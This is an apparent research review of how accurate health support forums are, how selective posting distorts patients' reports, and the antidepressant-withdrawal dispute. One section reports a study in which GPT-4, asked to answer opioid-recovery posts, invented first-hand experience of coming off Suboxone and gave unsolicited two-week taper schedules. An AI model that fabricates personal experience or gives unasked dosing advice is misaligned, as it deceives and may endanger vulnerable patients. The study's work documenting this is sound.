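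This method finds only the errors on the list. One poster wrote that autistic people are better than others at predicting what someone thinks and feels. The researchers counted that as a challenge to the empathy myth, although it is a sweeping claim that needs evidence of its own. The sample probably also made the forums look more accurate than they are, because Quora and Reddit tend to show popular posts first.

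The same study gives some support to the view that patients notice things before clinicians do. In March 2022 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5-TR, a text revision of its diagnostic manual. Caldwell-Harris and colleagues found all of its new ideas about autism in posts from 2017 to 2021. For example, the revised text says that people who communicate well may have subtler social difficulties. One poster wrote that a doctor had ruled out autism because the poster could hold a conversation. However, the researchers looked for matches and didn't count how many of the posters' other ideas were not in the manual.

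### Studies that found many

*The "Loci" of Misinformation and Its Correction* found mental health communities to be much less accurate. It compared communities led by peers with communities led by experts. The prevalence of misinformation was 32.4% in the peer-led communities and 21% in the expert-led ones, and nearly 60% of threads contained misinformation that nobody tried to correct. The type of illness made no significant difference, but misinformation was more likely when people discussed treatment, including the side effects of medicines and stopping treatment.

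*Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* examined 652 posts and 7,515 comments in a group for people with asthma, hay fever and eczema. 11% of the comments were useful, 12% were misleading, and 77% were neither. But 52% of the 1,698 comments that urged someone to change their behaviour were inaccurate. That is roughly 880 comments, close to the total number of misleading ones, so nearly all the misleading comments may have been ones that urged a change in behaviour.

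The figures for cancer are also high, though few of them describe conversations among patients. *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)*, a meta-analysis, estimated that 27% of posts contained misinformation and 21% contained harmful messages. Almost all the variation between the misinformation studies came from real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one site. *Assessing the role of conspiracy beliefs in oncological treatment decisions* cites an analysis of the 200 most popular social media articles on four common cancers, of which 32.5% contained misinformation, and a review in which the figure ranged from 11% to 100%. *Exposure and Reactions to Cancer Treatment Misinformation and Advice* gives a range of 30% to 80% for social media posts, with higher rates in posts about treatment. Many people who share popular articles don't have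 cancer, and some of the people who write them have something to sell. These figures are therefore compatible with the low one from the breast cancer list, where most members were patients or people close to them.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | False or misleading | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Esquivel and colleagues | 0.22% | All messages |
| Farrell | 6.3% and 16.2% | Replies that gave advice, on two sites |
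| *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* | 12% | All comments |
| Cole and colleagues | 14% | Assessments of whole threads |
| *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* | 52% | Comments urging a change in behaviour |
| *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* | Nearly 60% | Threads (uncorrected misinformation only) |

The error rate depends heavily on what is counted. Most of what people write in a support group is sympathy, thanks or further questions, so counting all of it gives a lower error rate than counting only advice. Counting threads raises the rate further, because one misleading comment is enough for the whole thread to count as misleading. The Danish group had between 11 and 12 comments per post. If every thread had that many, and misleading comments fell at random, about three-quarters of threads would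 contain at least one, even though only 12% of comments are misleading.

For an assistant, the error rate among pieces of advice is probably the most useful of these figures, because the assistant will pass on the advice. Even if 99.8% of a forum's messages are accurate, a developer who trains a model on its treatment tips may find more errors than that figure suggests.

Accuracy also varies by subject. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, a scoping review, describes one study of opioid use that found little misinformation, although its researchers had expected members to repeat the common belief that medication for addiction just replaces one drug with another. A study of eating disorders found a moderate amount, and there may be more because communities that promote eating disorders use codes to avoid notice.

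Moderation seems to help, but it doesn't fully explain why some forums are more accurate than others. Expert-led mental health communities had less misinformation than peer-led ones. Moderators in these communities posted as much misinformation as other members, relative to how much they wrote, but were more likely to correct other people's. The mailing list with the lowest rate of misinformation had no moderator. Its members were unusually engaged, and the people who posted or corrected false statements were among its most active users.

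The measured error rate can vary severalfold depending on who judges the statements. On the breast cancer list, the general practitioner flagged 32 statements as suspect, which would have given an error rate of 0.7%, three times the published figure, but the other two doctors cleared most of them. Farrell, a librarian, did all the coding alone and acknowledges that a health professional might have read some of the evidence differently.

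Judges also have to decide how to rate exaggeration. In *Online peer support in rheumatology*, a rheumatologist complained of a "myth" in support groups about hydroxychloroquine and loss of sight. The drug can damage the retina after years of use, which is why long-term users have regular eye checks, but this is uncommon at normal doses. A frightened patient's post might therefore exaggerate a real risk. Studies of accuracy also don't usually measure whether many true stories together give a false idea of how common a problem is.

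Finally, most of these studies measure accuracy by agreement with professional sources. That works well for a question such as whether antibiotics cure a cold, but less well where the professional advice is weak or about to change. A rater using NICE's old four-week advice would have marked a post wrong for telling a long-term antidepressant user to taper over a year, while a rater using the Royal College of Psychiatrists' current leaflet would mark it right. Professional advice also varies by country. Cole and colleagues' assessors worked in Britain, which didn't then routinely vaccinate children against chickenpox, so they could have marked down an American on Reddit for repeating standard American advice.

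### Seven scores for one thread

Cole and colleagues published every score, so readers can see how much assessors of the same thread disagreed. Lower scores are better. In the worst-rated thread, a parent posted a photograph of a child's spots on Reddit and asked whether they were chickenpox. Four doctors and three members of the public assessed the replies.

| Criterion | Doctor 1 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 | Doctor 6 | Public 4 | Public 5 | Public 6 |
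|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Completeness | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Good sense | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reader would act appropriately | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The doctors were harsher than the public, with an average total of 18 against about 12. But the doctors' totals differed by up to 10 points, more than the gap between the two groups. Doctor 4's scores alone would have put the thread in the second-best band, and Doctor 1's alone would have put it in the worst.

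The doctors disagreed most about what the parent would do. Doctors 1 and 6 both gave the thread the lowest mark for accuracy, but Doctor 1 expected the parent to act badly and Doctor 6 expected them to act fairly sensibly. Doctor 6 was closer, since the parent later wrote that they had seen a doctor, as some of the replies had advised.

A thread can score low because of something its replies left out. One doctor gave a score of 21 to a thread in which someone with HIV asked how others coped with depression, because no reply suggested professional help. A hospital consultant gave the same thread 15. A physician grading a chatbot with a rubric might make the same complaint, even though the replies had answered the person's question.

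### How members correct each other

A thread can contain a false statement and still leave its readers well informed. For example, someone coming off paroxetine might write that taking a tablet every other day is a gentle way to taper. This is an easy mistake to make, and one woman in Coe's survey said her GP had proposed skipping days.

First, somebody who knows better has to see the message. A member who has tried skipping days of paroxetine may remember the effects, because the drug leaves the body quickly enough that its level falls sharply on days without a tablet. That person then has to reply with the specific problem. Esquivel and colleagues accepted a correction only if it addressed the false statement and gave the right facts, so "Be careful" would not be enough. The member who posted the original advice, or someone else, may dispute the correction, and others may support one side.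 The person who asked then has to come back, read the exchange and decide whom to believe. If they later report what they did, future readers learn that too.

Members have habits that make this easier. *Managing the Personal Side of Health*, a study of patient message boards, describes people who name their source ("my oncologist told me that..."), warn that everyone's experience differs, rebut claims with the experience of their own support group, or endorse someone else's advice. Endorsements let newcomers see that more than one person holds a view. However, on the breast cancer list, three of the six members who corrected false statements had also posted some themselves.

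The process can fail at the first step, when a post gets no reply. *Comparing Health Forums* (Guimarães, Terolli and Weikum, 2021) found that this happened to about 35% of posts in the subreddits it covered on blood pressure, depression and diabetes. Posts on two dedicated health forums, Patient and Health Boards, were more likely to get an answer, and users there were more likely to return to the same discussion. Reddit users often replied once and left, which makes a back-and-forth over a disputed claim less likely. Even a busy thread may never get a correction, as the mental health communities show.

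Anyone who reads a post without its replies will miss any correction. Only three of the ten false statements on the breast cancer list went uncorrected, but someone reading single posts could have seen any of the ten without a correction. Any product that takes single posts out of threads has this problem.

Disagreement that isn't a formal correction is also lost when someone sees only one reply. In one Mumsnet thread from Cole and colleagues' sample, a mother asked whether five months was too young to expose her baby to chickenpox on purpose. Some parents saw little harm in it because their own children had caught it at that age without trouble. Others thought it dangerous, and several told her not to. She concluded that the best age to catch it was between two and six years old. Someone who saw only a reply from a relaxed parent would have got advice that the mother rejected after reading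 the rest. Even so, one doctor scored this thread 23 and another scored it 10.

A reply that is correct for the person who wrote it can also be wrong for someone else. Farrell notes that parents sometimes pass on what a doctor told them about their own child. In a withdrawal group, "my doctor said two weeks was fine" might come from someone who had taken the drug for a month. Another member of the thread can ask how long they took it, but someone who sees only that sentence can't.

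Cole and colleagues suspect that better information in a thread usually has more influence than worse information. Their evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes mainly from a few people who came back to say what they had decided. People who followed bad advice might be less inclined to do so.

### Posts that AI wrote

The four studies that found few errors all used posts from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, forum members have begun posting chatbot-written text, with or without saying so, and asking the group for a second opinion on chatbots' answers.

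Individual readers are poor at telling AI-written health advice from advice written by doctors. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 people in the UK three health questions, each with a reply from either a doctor on Reddit or GPT-3.5, and asked them to identify which had written it. Guessing would give an average of 1.5 correct answers out of 3. People who saw questions about diabetes averaged 1.42, which is no better than chance, and people who saw questions about back pain averaged 2.02. A short training exercise made no difference, and neither did having the condition or living with someone who had it.

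Participants relied on how human the writing felt. Many found the AI's diabetes replies warm and personal but its back pain replies generic. One person's advice for making a reply sound more human was to "lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". These clues are unreliable because a model can write warmly or bluntly on request. Current models would probably be harder to detect than GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. But AI replies may be easier to spot on a real forum, because the study's human replies came from doctors, who may sound more like a chatbot than patients do, and because forum members can often look up what else an account has posted.

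Groups might judge more accurately than individuals if members share what they notice. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where members judge together whether images, videos and audio clips are AI-generated. Anyone who says something is AI-generated must explain why. The same approach may not work for written health advice, which has no visible flaws such as misshapen hands.

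Online communities have responded to AI content with different rules. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that some creative subreddits ban it, some allow it under conditions, some exist for AI art and have special rules for it, and some don't mention it. Health communities face the same choice. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues studied five opioid-recovery subreddits in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), and one of them encourages members to disclose their use of AI. If readers can't tell whether AI wrote a reply, that rule depends almost entirely on members' honesty.

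It is also unclear what members should have to disclose about using AI. In *PeerPen* (2026), 15 people tried an AI tool for writing replies in online mental health communities. The tool made replying less draining and suggested other ways to offer support, but participants wanted to decide for themselves what to say and worried about whether readers would still trust them. Using AI to tidy up an account of one's own withdrawal is very different from asking it to invent one.

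Mittal and colleagues gave 17,341 posts from opioid-recovery subreddits to GPT-4 and used another model, Llama-3, to judge whether its replies followed the communities' norms. About 30% of the replies included "lived experience" that GPT-4 had made up. In one, GPT-4 wrote that it had come off Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction, and shared the poster's frustration. Only 5% of the replies referred to a credible source, often vaguely, and 35% broke the norm against prescriptive guidance, which covers unsolicited advice on doses. When someone mentioned only that they were considering a taper, GPT-4 set out a two-week schedule and added that most people could manage it.

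The researchers generated these replies with a 2023 model, so the percentages don't show how common such posts are on real forums. But they do reveal a problem with asking a model to behave like a good forum member. Members value first-hand experience and expect people to share it, and a model has none, so it could meet that expectation only by lying.

Forum members seldom check AI answers as a group, even when someone asks them to. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) examined 337 threads on House086, China's largest online community for lymphoma patients and their carers. Threads that mentioned AI rose from fewer than two a month after ChatGPT's release to more than 17 a month after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular in early 2025. Members responded at least partly to what the poster wanted in 81.6% of the threads, but in 73.3% nobody commented on the AI. Even when posters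 asked the group to weigh conflicting sources, usually including an AI answer, nobody commented on the AI in 71.1% of threads. He coded the threads with a language model and checked its work alone, so the exact percentages could shift with a second coder.

Members could still give people good answers. In one thread, a doctor had advised against a treatment and an AI had strongly recommended it. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms, only one of which carried particular risks for people with weakened immunity. In another, a carer had read in a chatbot's answer that the state would now pay for an expensive lymphoma drug. One member couldn't find the news, and another confirmed that patients still paid the full price. Members were good at catching claims like this, which they could look up and which would have cost someone money.

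Forum members were less careful about where an error came from. A frightened patient posted an AI's reading of a blood test, and one member replied that the AI had probably misread the report. But when he looked at the uploaded image, he found that the result really was abnormal. Members also posted AI-written summaries of new drugs and trials that sounded like review articles but cited no traceable sources. Others rarely engaged with such long posts, so any mistakes were likely to go uncorrected.

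He also had to remove 45 threads because of a single account that looked promotional. It posted near-identical recommendations for two AI tools under unrelated questions, and hardly anyone replied. It made over 80% of all mentions of both tools, so anyone counting mentions would have concluded that lymphoma patients were recommending them to each other.

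## What patients know from experience, and how forum reports distort it

Patients tell each other a lot that no medical reference work covers, such as how to wear a seat belt after breast surgery. They learned it by living with the condition, and clinicians often can't supply it. But because of selection bias, their accounts can give a badly wrong idea of how often a treatment works or does harm.

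### Learning by living with a condition

The American sociologist Thomasina Borkman introduced the term "experiential knowledge" in a 1976 paper on self-help groups. She used it to mean practical, concrete information held with the conviction that it is true because one has lived it. That conviction helps explain why a leaflet that calls withdrawal mild is unlikely to persuade someone whose own withdrawal was terrible. Borkman also thought that groups improve on what individuals know. Newcomers start with only their own story, but after hearing dozens of others they have some idea which parts are common and which are peculiar to one person.

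*Managing the Personal Side of Health* compared patients' knowledge of breast cancer with clinicians'. For patients' knowledge, the researchers used threads from three patient message boards and sections from two books by survivors. For clinicians' knowledge, they used an ask-the-doctor board and a popular book by a doctor. On the ask-the-doctor board, 96% of threads were mainly medical and 2% were mainly about personal matters such as home, work, family or self-care. On the patient boards, 46% were mainly medical, 35% were mainly personal, and the rest were both.

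About 41% of the recommendations on the patient boards came as stories about what the writer had done or been through, compared with none on the ask-the-doctor board. One patient recommended padding the shoulder strap of the seat belt after a mastectomy. Another, choosing between a mastectomy and a lumpectomy, had asked women who had been through surgery to send her photographs. Two checklists for choosing a doctor, one from a patient and one from a clinician, both covered communication style, but only the patient's included availability and ways to pay.

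The researchers conclude that experienced patients are not "amateur doctors" and offer something clinicians may not be able to provide. This conclusion fits the survivors' books better than the boards. In the books, 70% of sections were mainly personal, while on the boards medical threads outnumbered personal ones. A model trained on forum threads will therefore learn from a good deal of amateur medical advice as well as from personal experience, such as the advice about seat belts.

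*What E-patients Want From the Doctor-Patient Relationship* describes a division of expertise that the UK Department of Health once proposed. Under this proposal, people with long-term conditions are the experts on how the condition affects them, their social circumstances, their values and their attitude to risk, while professionals are the experts on diagnosis, prognosis, treatment options and the probability of each outcome. For example, a person coming off an antidepressant knows that she can't risk a bad month before her exams, and the prescriber knows how likely a bad month is. The division works less well when the prescriber doesn't know the likelihood either, or when patients have worked out a treatment option themselves, as withdrawal groups did with slow tapers.

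### Whether anyone believes them

Patients' knowledge has little effect if clinicians discount it. Carel and Kidd (2014), in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, argue that clinicians often do, and draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker to explain why this is unjust as well as mistaken. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. She calls it hermeneutical injustice when a society lacks the concepts people need to understand their experience and explain it to others.

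Carel witnessed an example of the first while shadowing a hospital consultant. A doctor was stitching a woman who had just given birth. She said it really hurt and asked whether he was using anaesthetic. He replied that there was no need, as he had nearly finished. An example of the second comes from antidepressant withdrawal. Someone who felt electric jolts in the head after missing a dose, and had no name for them, would have struggled to describe them to a GP who had never heard of them. With the patients' own term, "brain zaps", people could report the symptom and find others who had it.

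Carel and Kidd think doctors can believe patients too much as well as too little. They discuss people who fake or induce illness for psychological reasons, whom doctors tend to believe until the records contradict them. They argue from individual cases, so they can't show how common either mistake is.

An assistant can also believe a patient about a symptom without accepting her explanation of it. Suppose a user says that her brain zaps began two days after a dose cut, and that the drug has permanently damaged her brain. She is the authority on what she felt and when, but much less of an authority on the state of her brain. If the assistant replies that her depression may be returning and never mentions withdrawal, it makes the mistake that members of Coe's Facebook groups complained about in their doctors. If it accepts that the drug has caused permanent damage, it makes the opposite mistake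 of trusting her explanation too much.

Carel and Kidd's example of good practice is Kingston General Hospital in Ontario, which reorganised with patients' help after financial failure and many complaints. Staff there must consult a patient on every decision or explain why they didn't. A developer could adopt the same rule for decisions about an assistant's health answers.

### What experience can't show

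Critics of experiential knowledge point out that people who get better after trying something can't tell from that alone whether it helped. Someone who has a dreadful week during a taper, starts taking magnesium, and feels much better a week later may have improved for other reasons. Withdrawal symptoms often fade without treatment. People also tend to try remedies when they feel worst, and the week after the worst one is usually better whatever they do (regression to the mean). Expecting magnesium to help may also make someone feel better. De Barra's *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* mentions all three as reasons people wrongly credit a treatment. A thousand similar stories would not settle whether magnesium helps, because each has the same weakness. Settling it takes a trial that compares people who took magnesium with similar people who took a dummy pill.

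Defenders of experience can reply that some personal evidence is much better than this. If symptoms start within days of every dose cut and clear up soon after every return to the old dose, coincidence is unlikely. Drug safety specialists reason the same way when they stop a drug and restart it to see whether it caused a reaction. Expectation could still contribute to the symptoms, because the person knows when the dose changed. Other useful knowledge hardly depends on working out causes, as when a woman puts a pillow under her seat belt and can feel at once whether it hurts less.

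They can also reply that professional evidence has gaps. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) found selective reporting of results in research on 40 conditions, and trials of antidepressants are among the best-known cases. Trials also report average responses, which are a poor guide to who will benefit, as Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective* points out. These are good reasons to read guidelines critically, but they don't make the magnesium story stronger evidence.

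For a person who wants to stop an antidepressant, the limits look roughly like this:

| Question | Can members' accounts answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does withdrawal happen? | Yes, if many people describe similar symptoms soon after a dose cut |
| What does it feel like? | Yes, often better than a leaflet can |
| How do people manage tiny doses or a working day? | Yes, though a pharmacist should check any method of splitting doses |
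| What do people mind most about it? | Yes, for the kind of people who post |
| How often is it severe? | No, because nobody has counted the people who stopped and never posted |
| Is a slow taper better than a faster one? | No, because people who choose each may differ in other ways |
| Why did this symptom appear? | Only sometimes, for example if it returns with every cut |

### How true stories add up to a false rate

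Forum posts can misrepresent how often a remedy works even when every post is true. Suppose 1,000 people try a remedy that does nothing, and 200 of them (20%) improve, as they would have without it. People like to share good news, so 30% of those who improve write a post, compared with 5% of the others. The forum then has 60 posts from people who improved (30% of 200) and 40 from people who didn't (5% of 800). A reader who judges by the posts would put the success rate at 60%.

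In general, if a share p of people improve, and they post at rate a while the others post at rate b, the share of posts that report improvement is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The odds of improvement among posts equal the true odds multiplied by a/b. Here the true odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and people who improve are six times as likely to post, so the odds on the forum are 1.5, or 60%. A reader who sees 60% can't work out the true rate without knowing a/b, which can't be determined from the posts. The true rate would be 60% if everyone were equally likely to post, but about 7% if people who improve were 20 times as likely to. Reading ten times as many posts from the same forum wouldn't help the reader tell which is right.

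Forum posts can reveal a drug's harm while making it look much more common than it is. Suppose a drug harms 1% of the people who use it. Out of 10,000 users, 100 suffer the harm and 40% of them post about it, while 2% of the other 9,900 post about the drug. That makes 40 posts that report the harm and 198 that don't, so about 17% of posts report something that happens to 1% of users. Someone who took the 17% as the risk would overestimate it by a factor of about 17. But someone who only wanted to know whether the drug could cause this harm would have 40 accounts to investigate, whereas a trial with 100 people on the drug would have a better than one-in-three chance of including no cases.

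Real reviews show a gap of this kind. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compares Amazon reviews of a book on the Atkins diet with a clinical trial in which people followed the same book. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 people in the trial (27%). For selection alone to explain the gap, people who lost that much would have to be about 35 times as likely as the others to write a review. Other factors probably contributed. The reviewers may have been heavier to start with, and people who gave up the diet would be unlikely to review six months of it.

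In the later study of cholesterol products, de Barra found that people who reviewed Benecol reported an average fall in cholesterol of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 mg/dl in trials. He compared changes from start to finish in both groups, so placebo effects and regression to the mean should have affected both. The difference of 31 mg/dl was about six times the benefit that the trials attributed to the product itself.

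Selective reporting can make the worse of two treatments look better, even when people with better outcomes are always more likely to report. De Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment, there is a possible worse one that would look better under some such pattern of reporting. Suppose that 1,000 very ill people try each of two treatments, and that half recover fully on either. On treatment A the other half recover partly, while on treatment B they stay very ill. Of those who recover fully, 30% post about it, compared with 10% of those who recover partly and 1% of those who stay very ill. Treatment A gets 150 posts about full recovery and 50 about partial recovery, so 75% of its posts describe a full recovery. Treatment B gets 150 posts about full recovery and only 5 about failure, so the figure is 97%, and B looks better because the people it failed rarely post.

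The same researchers tested how reviews affect choices in experiments with about 100 people each. Participants strongly preferred a diet whose reviews had Amazon's usual high ratings to one whose reviews matched typical satisfaction. Differences in reported weight loss alone did not affect their choice. An assistant that corrects the numbers in a set of posts but keeps their enthusiasm might therefore still mislead people.

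Selection can also make a treatment look worse. If, hypothetically, 10% of people who stopped an antidepressant had severe withdrawal, and they were 20 times as likely as the rest to join a withdrawal group, about 69% of the group's members would have had severe withdrawal. The size and direction of the error vary from one forum to another, so a developer can't discount all forum claims by the same amount. Any statistical correction needs information from outside the forum about who posts.

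### Finding side effects in posts

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on side-effect reports from doctors, patients and companies, but many side effects go unreported. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that under-reporting in France was between 78% and 99% from 1997 to 2002. Researchers have therefore searched patients' posts for harms that the official systems missed or found late. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began working with PatientsLikeMe, a patient networking site, according to *Analysis of Patient Narratives in Disease Blogs on the Internet*.

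Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box*, reviewed 14 studies that searched social media for early signs of harms that later led regulators to strengthen a warning, change a label or withdraw a drug. Nine concluded that posts could have revealed the problem three months to nine years before the regulator acted, and eight of the nine used specialised health sites. In one of these nine studies, researchers found posts linking statins to problems with thinking and memory up to nine years before the FDA changed the label in 2012. The other five studies had modest or negative results.

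These lead times probably exaggerate how useful the posts would have been. The researchers usually knew which drugs had turned out to be harmful, whereas a regulator at the time would have had to pick out the right complaint from thousands of others. Regulators also receive reports long before they act on them. In December 2010 somebody posted about inflamed blood vessels linked to dronedarone, a heart rhythm drug, 16 months before the FDA reported the problem. But the FDA's database had already received its first case in July 2010.

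*Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) reports a broader test by WEB-RADR, a European public-private project. The researchers applied standard detection methods to millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs and checked the results against two sets of known safety problems. They did the same with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports.

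| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 validated safety signals: found early | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| 62 FDA label changes: found early | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |
| Ability to tell real signals from false ones, first set (guessing = 0.5) | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |

The posts did no better than guessing, and Caster and colleagues advised against diverting effort from other safety work to this method. Their result is weaker evidence about patient forums, where people write at greater length about one condition. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) also criticises the software for relying mainly on matching words to a list, which misses many of the ways patients describe symptoms. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* had better results, with up to 12 of 32 signals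 appearing earlier in the forums than in VigiBase.

Golder and colleagues reviewed 60 studies that compared posts with another source. In 24 of them, posts included new or unexpected side effects. Nine found that side effects appeared earlier in posts, while three suggested that routinely monitoring posts wouldn't detect them earlier. Many found that posts described few serious effects. Only 13 of the 60 tried to separate people's own experiences from other mentions of a side effect, and only six tried to exclude bots or spam. Both omissions matter more now that chatbots can write convincing accounts of side effects nobody had.

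The evidence supports using health forums to supplement official reporting, especially for milder symptoms that patients notice and doctors don't record. It gives much less reason to expect early warning from general social networks. Official reports have a selection problem too, since people choose whether to send them, and regulators treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate rather than a measure of risk. An assistant could treat forum posts similarly by telling a user that other people describe a symptom, but that the posts can't show how common it is.

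### Who is missing

Older people are often missing from online accounts. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared posts on the review site Ask a Patient with reports to the FDA. People who posted about the statin atorvastatin were 54 years old on average, compared with 64 in the FDA reports. The posts also described milder problems. For pain linked to atorvastatin, 2.5% of the posts described a serious event, compared with 38.2% of the FDA reports.

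Some of the people with the worst outcomes can't post because they are too ill or have died. This can make a dangerous treatment look good, and doctors have made the same mistake. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting may have seemed to work partly because it killed the weakest patients, so the survivors looked healthier than people who hadn't been bled. Members who recover may also leave a forum without saying so. People who rarely use the internet, or don't write easily in the forum's language, are missing regardless of how their treatment went.

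Forums can also include people who don't have the condition. Of the autism posts that Caldwell-Harris and colleagues studied, 22% came from people who mentioned an official diagnosis and 43% from people who had identified themselves as autistic. Getting a diagnosis as an adult can be hard, so many of the second group may well be right, but a researcher can't tell from a post whether its writer is autistic.

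Readers could more easily allow for these gaps if posts included basic medical details. Most drug review sites don't require reviewers to give their dose, length of treatment, severity of illness or other medications, according to *Assessment of Web-Based Consumer Reviews as a Resource for Drug Performance*. A 75-year-old who takes an antidepressant along with several heart drugs might read hundreds of withdrawal stories without learning whether any of the writers were in a similar position.

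## Disputes between patient communities and guidelines, and how they ended

Some disagreements between patients and professional bodies have lasted long enough for better evidence to become available. This section describes five. A trial supported patients who had built their own insulin systems, but trials did not support opening neck veins to treat multiple sclerosis, as some patients had wanted. People with ALS tried lithium, and their own data showed that it didn't help. Patients also helped persuade guideline writers to change their advice on antidepressant withdrawal and on exercise for ME/CFS, although experts still argue about the evidence on both.

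### Antidepressant withdrawal

Adele Framer's *The Future of Withdrawal Studies Is Already Written* reports that by 2005 thousands of people were describing withdrawal from antidepressants or benzodiazepines on about a dozen forums. Framer, who had been through a long withdrawal from paroxetine, founded Surviving Antidepressants in 2011. The site advised people to cut their current dose by about a tenth each month. By January 2026, when it became read-only, 23,740 people had registered and about 6,000 had posted accounts of their own withdrawal over time.

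NICE's four-week advice dated from 2009. The professional literature described the symptoms as "mild and brief", a phrase that the National Elf Service traces to a consensus panel linked to the drug company Eli Lilly.

Forum members often found the last few milligrams the hardest to give up. Mark Horowitz, a researcher who had failed to come off an antidepressant after 15 years, joined the forum and developed an explanation there. Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The share of transporters blocked rises steeply at low doses and then levels off. As a rough illustration, suppose a dose of D milligrams blocks a share D/(D + 4). Then 20 mg blocks 83%, 10 mg 71% and 5 mg 56%. Going from 20 mg to 10 mg lowers the share by 12 points, while going from 5 mg to nothing lowers it by 56. Making each cut smaller than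 the last spreads the change more evenly, which is called hyperbolic tapering. This makes a slow finish plausible, but it doesn't show how slow the taper needs to be.

In May 2019 the Royal College of Psychiatrists acknowledged that some patients have severe symptoms that last much longer than the guidance suggested. Hawkes (2019), in *Royal College of Psychiatrists adds voice to concerns over NICE guidance*, called the College "a late recruit" to a campaign already under way in the press, medical journals and social media. Horowitz later co-wrote the College's leaflet on stopping, so a developer who finds similar advice in the leaflet and on the forum hasn't found two independent sources.

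In 2022, NICE changed its advice. Its *Depression in adults* guideline now lets patients set the pace and tells prescribers to wait until any symptoms have gone or become tolerable before the next cut. It suggests halving the dose at each step, then possibly cutting by a quarter each time once the dose is low. Three halvings followed by cuts of a quarter would take ten steps to get below 2% of the starting dose, compared with 38 steps for cuts of a tenth. NICE accepted much of what patients said about the problem but did not adopt the forum's schedule. It is unclear how closely prescribers follow this advice, because NICE's *Quality statement 4* (2023) identifies no routine national data on how many people taper in stages.

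### How common withdrawal is

A 2019 review estimated that 56% of people who stop taking antidepressants get withdrawal symptoms, and that nearly half of those people describe the symptoms as severe. It relied partly on online surveys, which attract people who have had trouble. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) reported much lower figures from 79 studies of 21,002 patients. It found that 31% of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, as did 17% of people who stopped a placebo. It estimated that stopping the drug caused symptoms in about 15% of people. When it compared drug and placebo only within the same randomised trials, the difference was 8 percentage points.

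Severe symptoms affected 2.8% of people who stopped the drug and 0.6% of those who stopped a placebo. At that rate, 28,000 of every million people who stopped the drug would have severe symptoms. A prescriber could fairly call such symptoms uncommon, even though 28,000 people would be enough to fill several large forums.

Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, objected to how the original studies had looked for symptoms. In 52 of the 62 groups of patients behind the 31% figure, researchers had relied on adverse event reports, open questions or clinicians' judgement, or hadn't given a method. On average, the patients had taken the drug for less than six months, and the most common follow-up period was two weeks. Moncrieff and colleagues kept only the five studies that had asked about withdrawal symptoms systematically. Of the 601 people in them,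 55% had symptoms (confidence interval 31% to 81%).

Henssler's team replied in *Double counting, double standards* (Baethge, Bschor and Henssler, 2025) that this reanalysis left out 97% of their patients and ignored the placebo results. They cite a study in which 44% of people reported symptoms on a withdrawal questionnaire after stopping a placebo. They also say the five studies mostly covered the drugs with the highest rates. They admit one counting error, but say that correcting it and accepting their critics' other figures leaves the result at 31%.

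Asking about a long list of symptoms probably overcounts withdrawal by including ordinary headaches and bad nights, while waiting for people to complain probably misses some real cases. The reanalysis also provides little evidence about long-term users, because in four of its five studies people had taken the drug for 12 weeks or less.

*Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 randomised trials with 17,828 participants. A week after stopping, people had on average about one more symptom on a 43-item checklist than people who had continued the drug or taken a placebo. That is below the usual threshold of four for a clinically important syndrome. But it doesn't rule out a badly affected minority, because the average would also be one if 10% of people had ten extra symptoms and everyone else had none.

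The trials were also poorly suited to showing how long to taper. In 44 of them people stopped abruptly or within a week, and 38 followed people for two weeks at most, Rey reports in *Results from largest review of its kind on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms*. A psychiatrist's essay, *Playing Whack-a-Mole With the Uncertainties of Antidepressant Withdrawal*, adds that the checklist doesn't grade severity and that its original version leaves out brain zaps. The essay accepts that withdrawal is modest for the average patient but warns the profession against complacency. Allan Young, a psychiatrist quoted by Rey, instead called for official guidance to change in light of the review.

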